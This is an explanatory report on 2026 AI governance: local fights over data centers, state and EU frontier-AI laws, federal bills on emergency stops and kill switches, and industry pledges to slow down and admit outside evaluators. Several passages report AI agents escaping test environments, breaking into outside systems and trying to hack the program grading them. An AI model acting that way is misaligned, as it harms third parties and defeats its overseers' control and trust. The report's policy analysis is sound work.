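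Opposition to data centers also crosses party lines more than almost any other AI issue. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the local measures. This may be why Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both turned against data centers over the summer. Abbott, a Republican, still lost in November's Democratic wave, while Shapiro, a Democrat, won.

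### What did people have against data centers?

Voters mostly objected to the data centers themselves. Their main worry was higher electricity prices, according to Reason. Trapnell also cites water use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and land use. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the local votes to anger about utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

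Some of the hostility does seem to be about AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared for the careers they were just starting. Mills reported that Mamo told a Newsweek webinar a week after the election that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

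Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about billionaires, inequality and the future. That is plausible, since people can vote on a planning application but few have ever had a chance to vote on whether OpenAI may train its next model. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people hated both the construction and a technology whose makers say it will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

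A weakness of the proxy theory is that it can explain any vote against a data center, whatever the voter's motive. Noise and power bills are enough to explain most of these votes, since Americans have long fought warehouses, landfills and wind farms for similar reasons. Researchers could separate the motives by describing the same building to some people as an AI laboratory's training site and to others as a bank's data storage site. If opposition was nearly the same in both groups, fear of AI would be a small part of it. Researchers could also offer people free electricity and see who still objected.

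The distinction matters because a developer can deal with complaints about bills and water by paying for its own power plant and recycling its cooling water. Neither would help someone who voted against a data center because she fears a superintelligence. Cygnal's respondents put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, so there is support for controls of some kind. But people who want a crackdown on drug makers are usually thinking of prices, so wanting one on AI companies may not reflect a fear of catastrophe.

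### Do blocked data centers slow frontier AI?

Companies need enormous amounts of computing to train frontier systems, so a shortage of data centers could in principle slow them down, whatever the voters' motives were. Marc Levy of the Associated Press wrote in August that opposition to data centers had "thrown a wrench into the plans of the world's richest companies" (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*), but this disruption may not slow AI development.

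The best-known estimate of the disruption comes from Data Center Watch, which counted at least 75 projects blocked or delayed in early 2026, worth roughly $130 billion. In 2025, industry executives estimated that an AI data center cost very roughly $50 billion per gigawatt of power, including the chips. At that price, $130 billion would buy about 2.6 gigawatts, as much as two or three of the largest AI sites under construction. If the developers' announced figures covered only buildings and power equipment, the affected capacity could be around 10 gigawatts. Either amount is large, but many of the projects were delayed rather than cancelled, and many would have done ordinary work such as storing files or answering chatbot users' questions.

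If opposition leaves a company with a share *s* of the computing capacity it would otherwise have had, the company would reach any given level of capacity log(1/*s*) ÷ log(4) years late. This assumes that its capacity would otherwise quadruple every year, which is about how fast the computing used to train frontier models grew in the early 2020s. Losing a quarter of its capacity would then delay the company by about two and a half months, and losing half would delay it by six months.

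A lasting fall in the growth rate would do more. A company whose capacity tripled each year instead of quadrupling would be more than seven months behind after three years, and would keep falling further behind.

These figures are probably too high for frontier training, because companies can protect it by making customers wait, raising prices or using smaller models for routine work. Better algorithms also let them do more with the same chips. Companies can also build elsewhere, since each needs only a few very large sites and can choose among thousands of places. Mamo pointed out that parts of the country still want the investment. A ban in Granville, Ohio, gives residents real power over what happens there, but a company that builds in the next county loses only some time and money.

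Construction may also move abroad, where American voters, courts and regulators would have less control over it. And stopping construction doesn't let outsiders see which systems a company is training or whether they are safe.

A statewide limit would be harder to avoid. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott in Texas, plans a moratorium on data centers. Texas, Ohio and Georgia are among the main places where companies are building, and all three elected governors critical of data centers. If all three states stopped construction at once, developers would struggle to find enough power elsewhere quickly. But in Texas, Democrats won only the state House and Republicans kept the Senate, so a moratorium that needs a new law could fail in the Senate.

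## What binding rules have governments adopted?

Congress had passed no law to control frontier systems by early December 2026. The companies that build them do face some binding rules, but these come from the European Union and a few American states. The penalties and most of the reporting deadlines for the states are from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026):

| Law | Status | What companies must do | Who checks | Largest penalty |
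|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans and reports on new models; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue | $3 million for a repeat violation |
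| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed May 2026; not yet in effect in July | Much the same as New York, plus independent audits | Auditors whom the companies hire | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU's AI Act | Enforceable against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

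### From a veto to three state laws

California nearly adopted a much stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to build in a way to shut them down completely, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it targeted models based on their size rather than how dangerously people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

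A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mostly requires companies to be open about risks. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, they must also update the plan every year and, before releasing a new model, publish a report on its abilities and risk tests.

However, a company largely decides what its plan contains. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Musk's company xAI complies with a cursory document, although Musk often warns about superintelligence. A $1 million fine is also small for a company that spends billions on computing.

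New York weakened its law in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90%, and brought the text much closer to California's law.

Both governors signed before Anthropic announced Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so neither event can explain these laws. Legislators who were already worried proposed them, and industry opposition and the governors' caution help explain why the laws ended up so mild. Polls at the time showed majority support for regulation, but there is little sign that voters were demanding these particular bills.

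Illinois went further by requiring audits. Bullock thinks these could become a formality, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors would then compete to be the least troublesome, and the main deterrent to hiring a lenient one would be the chance of a lawsuit after something went wrong. Illinois's law requires "demonstrated competence" from auditors but gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed rules.

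California's next laws try to deal with this problem. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that neither law includes the kill switch from SB 1047.

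On 18 September, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newsom ordered his officials to put the law on independent oversight into effect sooner. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) lists him among several possible presidential candidates who had rushed to show that they took AI seriously. His order is one of the clearer cases of public alarm affecting a binding rule. The alarm sped up a law that legislators had written before it began, much as John Kingdon's model of policy windows would predict. But an order of this kind directs state agencies and by itself gives companies no new duties.

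### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has much stronger powers than any American state. It proposed the AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and policing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled" to cover general-purpose models as well after ChatGPT came out. France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules for these models, partly to protect their own AI companies, but the final law still regulated the models. The release of ChatGPT and officials' judgement therefore explain the European rules better than public fear of extinction does.

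The strictest duties apply to makers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The makers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a company for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to fix a problem. If that fails, it can restrict the model or remove it from the European market. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, which is hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

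The Commission has not yet used the strongest of these powers against a frontier company. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The security incidents clearly prompted this scrutiny.

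Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. The outcome may depend on whether the agents ran on models already on sale in Europe. If the exemption applies, the law has a serious gap, since a model can escape from its developer's computers before it goes on sale. The Commission also can't stop an American company from training a model in Texas, though it can keep that model out of Europe.

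### The White House starts reviewing models

The most forceful American action of 2026 relied on export powers rather than a law about AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. A vulnerability had alarmed officials, though people disagreed about how serious it was. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

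So the federal government can stop a frontier system when it wants to. But Bullock considers the legal basis questionable, and the company had no fair procedure for contesting the decision. Nobody outside the administration could have required the order or can count on the government to issue another. Anthropic was offering the public a newer version, Fable 5.2, by November.

Earlier in June, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order to create a voluntary review. Developers can share a model with the government before releasing it, so that agencies can test how well it carries out cyberattacks, but a company that refuses to take part faces no penalty. According to Bullock, the National Security Agency leads the programme, and Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists the Treasury as a co-leader of the framework. The agencies had until 1 August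 to set up a classified test that determines which systems count as a "covered frontier model", according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Because that test measures cyber abilities, a model that is mainly a biological danger might not qualify.

The public doesn't know how the review works. LaCasse reports that the White House outlined the framework to a handful of technology companies in August but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the framework's release, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to many government records.

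The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, because companies could train their models to pass and attackers could learn what to look for. These reasons don't justify hiding who reviews the models, how long reviews take or what happens when a model does badly. Outsiders need that information to tell whether a review was thorough.

Mythos seems to have driven the change. According to Bullock, administration officials had dismissed AI's national security risks for months, but began to consider compulsory licences after Anthropic announced the model in April. They acted well before Coxon's warning, and the public alarm in September did not persuade Trump to go further. Later that month, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

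### Should federal law override the states?

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, without replacing state rules with federal ones. The Senate removed the measure from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In a letter, Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused the technology industry of trying to sneak the measure into the annual defence bill (Office of Sen. Ed Markey, 2025). The second attempt also failed.

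On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and asked for draft legislation for Congress. The order came from the administration's hostility to regulation and from an industry that had long lobbied for a single set of light rules. The public was divided on whether federal rules should override state laws. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, states could still pass and enforce their own. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois and California passed further laws in 2026.

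In June 2026 two members of the House proposed a compromise, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the ten-year ban. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had long wanted more oversight of AI and wrote that she supported the bill because of Mythos. The draft would have made the disclosure rules in the state laws national. Licensed auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months, and fines could have reached $1 million a day. In exchange, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

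Supporters of preemption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in each state, as the Republican sponsors do in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The three existing state laws on frontier systems are so similar that complying with all of them shouldn't be very hard, so this argument is mostly about future laws. Bullock makes a better case for a federal law. The Commerce Department has written detailed regulations for decades, and it could set minimum standards for safety plans and revoke the licences of lenient auditors. No state agency has comparable staff or experience. The federal government would also have to handle a serious emergency, and it needs time to learn how to regulate AI before one happens.

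Opponents object that a weak federal law would prevent states from passing stronger ones. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". States have also acted faster than Congress. If AI becomes much more dangerous in 2027 or 2028, a state might pass a tougher law within months, unless Congress has already forbidden it.

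It is legally difficult to determine how many laws the draft would have cancelled. Bullock expects that courts would consider what a state law does as well as what it says. He draws a comparison to a Supreme Court case about pig slaughter. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, so California instead banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated animals. The court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Similarly, the draft could have cancelled a state law on how companies offer chatbots to children if companies could obey that law only by training their models differently. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have cancelled parts of a Texas law against building AI to make child sexual abuse material.

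He therefore judged that the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. He would accept a federal audit rule that replaced only state audit rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, also wants preemption to be narrow and conditional.

Replacing state rules with a federal one seems right, provided that the federal rule is working before the state rules lapse. The draft didn't meet that condition, because it would have blocked state laws on subjects it barely covered. It would also have weakened the states' bargaining position. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division*, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, tells the industry that it can have rules "from 17 states" or from Congress, an argument that works only while states can still legislate.

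### An emergency stop, a kill switch and a ban

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft over seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It would block only state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and would protect laws on children and on how people use AI. Bullock still saw flaws in this version but called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

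The new bill also includes a power to stop a company. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would work as follows:

1. Each of the very largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, hires a licensed outside body to assess its precautions continuously.
2. If that body finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
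3. The secretary may then order the company to suspend work on the model, its release or its use inside the company. A first order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
4. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation is a crime. The company can challenge the order in court.

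Under this procedure, an order like the one against Fable 5 would need written reasons and an end date, at least if officials justified it by an imminent catastrophe. The third step is the weak point, because the assessor must refer the danger but the secretary doesn't have to act. Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that he would also choose the official who runs the system day to day, without a Senate vote. The bill's standard for adequate precautions is also lenient, because they need only ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and companies racing to build superintelligence expect enormous benefits.

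Rep. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that same week. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The bill came only days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped, which suggests that the incident affected at least its timing. The FRONTIER Act had already been in development for weeks.

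On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill that goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such AI and get the department's approval before releasing it. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press.

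Nobody can measure superintelligence precisely, so the bill would ban systems with warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But many ordinary systems can already deceive people to some degree, so a department that applied this list strictly might ban much more than superintelligence.

Sanders had wanted a ban before Coxon resigned, and the September alarm won him an audience for it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised him and Casar but preferred a "more measured approach". Most Americans favour slowing AI down over stopping it, which is closer to the alliance's position than to the bill.

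### September's alarm and the new Congress

Coxon's resignation prompted serious talks in Congress. LaCasse, citing Semafor, writes that it was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating by 10 September. As the Republican majority leader, Thune could have brought such a bill to a vote. OpenAI had also emailed congressional offices the day after the resignation to ask for "foundational" safety legislation. On 16 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged House leaders to pass a law "before true catastrophes occur", in a letter that Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

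That same day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for passing a law before the midterms as "essentially shut". Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

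Besides being short of time, lawmakers couldn't agree on what to do, and Trump opposed regulation, as Roll Call noted in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Politicians had started negotiating because of public concern, but two or three weeks was too little time to settle disputes over preemption that had lasted more than a year.

All these bills expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and can choose which bills get a vote, but they still can't make law alone. Londono (2026) stresses in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law will need to survive Trump's veto, and argues that this favours light rules.

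Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. About 262 Democrats voted in November on their nominee for speaker, so they would need nearly 30 House Republicans to join them. They should hold about 54 Senate seats, which is about 13 short. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. A version of the FRONTIER Act might get that many votes, particularly if AI companies wanted its single national standard, but the Sanders-Casar bill almost certainly wouldn't.

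Democrats also disagree about their own plan. Their House commission on AI criticised Obernolte and Trahan's draft, and Lieu promised in June to have an alternative ready for Jeffries by the end of the year, according to the Miami Herald. On 20 November, senators were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September, in a letter that cited Coxon's resignation, according to his office's announcement, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. House Democrats have discussed a select committee for their own chamber, although members who already oversee AI on other committees may not want to share the work.

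Investigations are easier than laws because Trump can't veto them. From January, Democratic committee leaders can issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. They could ask what OpenAI knew before its agents escaped, or how the White House reviews models. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has already sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in at Hugging Face. Subpoenas would let outsiders see much more of what the companies do, but wouldn't give Congress the power to stop it.

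AI safety will also have to compete with other topics for investigators' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' stated plans. The latest entries are about the chipmaker Nvidia's compliance with export controls and the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

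## Have AI companies slowed down or accepted outside scrutiny?

The leading AI companies promised to restrain themselves while Congress argued about rules. On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. His second reason was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned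 could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He had not always favoured slowing down. He thought models in 2023 were so weak that studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument about 2023 is reasonable for researchers, but governments could have used the extra time too. The European Union took more than five years after proposing its AI Act to gain the power to fine the maker of a frontier system.

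### The three steps

Amodei's plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside assessors access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to judge whether its models and training methods are aligned. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
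2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law might otherwise get in the way.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Evaluators come first because, without them, nobody outside a company can tell whether it is keeping a promise to slow down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

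In September, Amodei discussed a "speed limit" on self-improving AI mainly as something rival governments might one day agree on. On 30 November, he proposed that American law impose one, as one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models, so that people had time to examine it first. The Straits Times reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

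The other four principles were risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators embedded at every frontier company, and a rule against training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The government could block a company from selling a dangerous model or using it internally. Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

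### Who agreed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace frontier AI development. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to Brewster's *'Dario is right'* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter article about Amodei's two essays. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all need, did not agree. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown and that President Donald Trump blamed the alarm on "very negative forces".

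Agreeing required little commitment. Musk had also backed a pause in March 2023, but he still planned a rival to ChatGPT. Altman was more specific, saying in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. But outsiders can't observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have moved, and customers would see much the same series of new products whether or not the company kept this pledge.

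The next industry promise was even vaguer. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised it as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start.

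### New models kept appearing

Companies continued to bring out more capable models in the ten weeks after the essay. These are some of the frontier systems that appeared on either side of it. The later dates are those of launch documents or published tests, so a model may have come out slightly earlier:

| When | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos, for selected organisations only | Anthropic |
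| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI |

The table shows no sign of a slowdown, but this doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. Nobody had promised to stop releasing models, and companies probably trained some of these before September.

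Anthropic's decision to restrict the release of Mythos, sometimes cited as proof that companies can hold back, came five months before the essay and limited who could use the model, not how fast Anthropic built the next one. By June the company was selling a model of the same class to the public.

OpenAI had paused training twice by late September, but in response to its agents' escapes rather than to pace itself. It also postponed selling shares to the public. Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, reported that the sale had moved into 2027, and Altman later said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders. It didn't leave the company short of money for training, since OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of roughly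 $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Staying private also postpones the detailed disclosures that American law requires of companies selling shares to the public.

On 22 November OpenAI published a more direct measure of speed, the pretraining loss of its models. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If *p* were always 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69, and if it were always 0.6, the loss would be about 0.51.

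METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier systems, calculated from these figures that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Most of the acceleration came before September, and the data cover only OpenAI, so they can't show whether the industry kept its word. Even if OpenAI halved its speed, its loss would still fall about three and a half times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025.

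### Fourteen days and six weeks

Anthropic announced the first measurable delays on 30 November. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research that makes future models more capable, although staff can use it for safety and security work during that time.

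Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. That pause can't be much more than a few weeks old, since Fable 5.2 came out in November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment. The company had already found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident prompted the company to postpone pretraining.

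Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, and has tried to estimate how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the group's mathematical model of AI progress to predict the typical delay before AI reaches two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
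|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland predicted that the six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects that his model slightly underestimates the effect. The predicted delay is so short because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the postponement, so they will have better methods when the run starts than they would have had in November.

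These are medians from a very uncertain model. For the longer waiting period, Lifland also generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. A company could get around a real rule by calling each new version only slightly more capable than the last. Lifland still thought the 14-day wait was worth having, partly as practice for longer ones.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much less patient. He had compared the September plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have described the car as slowing only to 85. He optimistically assumed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would separate the start of rapid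 self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add a delay of at most 84 days, because the company can keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

Investors seemed untroubled. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic had sold $81 billion of shares in November, the largest initial offering on record. According to the Straits Times, the share price had dipped below the original $83 the week before the announcement but rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning of 30 November. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise makes it harder to argue that investors would punish a company for a six-week delay. Shareholders may also have judged that the delay would hurt Anthropic very little, which would agree with Lifland's estimate.

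Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, by Parekh's account. Anthropic can therefore abandon them whenever it likes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside scrutiny has progressed further than slowing down. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" in September and said that OpenAI would have them too. Both companies announced agreements that autumn:

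| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff, with access similar to an employee's; other evaluators get less | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Who may publish | METR, without a company veto; other evaluators have more limited rights | All four, independently |
| What the company may hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it may also ask for a delay in publication |

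Anthropic's agreement with METR looks stronger. A broad right to remove confidential information could cover almost anything interesting at an AI company, and a delay of a few weeks can make a warning about a new model useless. But OpenAI has let in four organisations with different specialities, which are less likely to share a blind spot.

METR seems to have real freedom to publish. According to The Straits Times, it reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, an awkward finding for a company that had promised to slow down.

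Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners are backed by a government agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can warn the public that a training run is dangerous, but it can't stop the run. No law requires either company to renew its agreement with an evaluator that has embarrassed it. The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to act on an assessor's warning.

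### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, less than a month after Altman endorsed the idea, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It told the Associated Press that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

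Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous secrets needs rules about who can share them, and safety researchers can break those rules. The company can also enforce those rules more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge the case, an outsider would have to read the messages to METR and know how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material.

Whoever was right, an OpenAI engineer who notices something worrying now knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute that involved METR, and may decide to say less to the on-site evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a list of what staff may tell evaluators without permission. It has reason to want more candour, since Basu cites a New York Times report that its executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

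### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders?

Anthropic's public share offering gave outsiders almost no power over the company, less than such offerings usually do. According to Fortune's account of its October filing, control is split between a trust and the co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else.

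The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the company's rules allow amendments to it.

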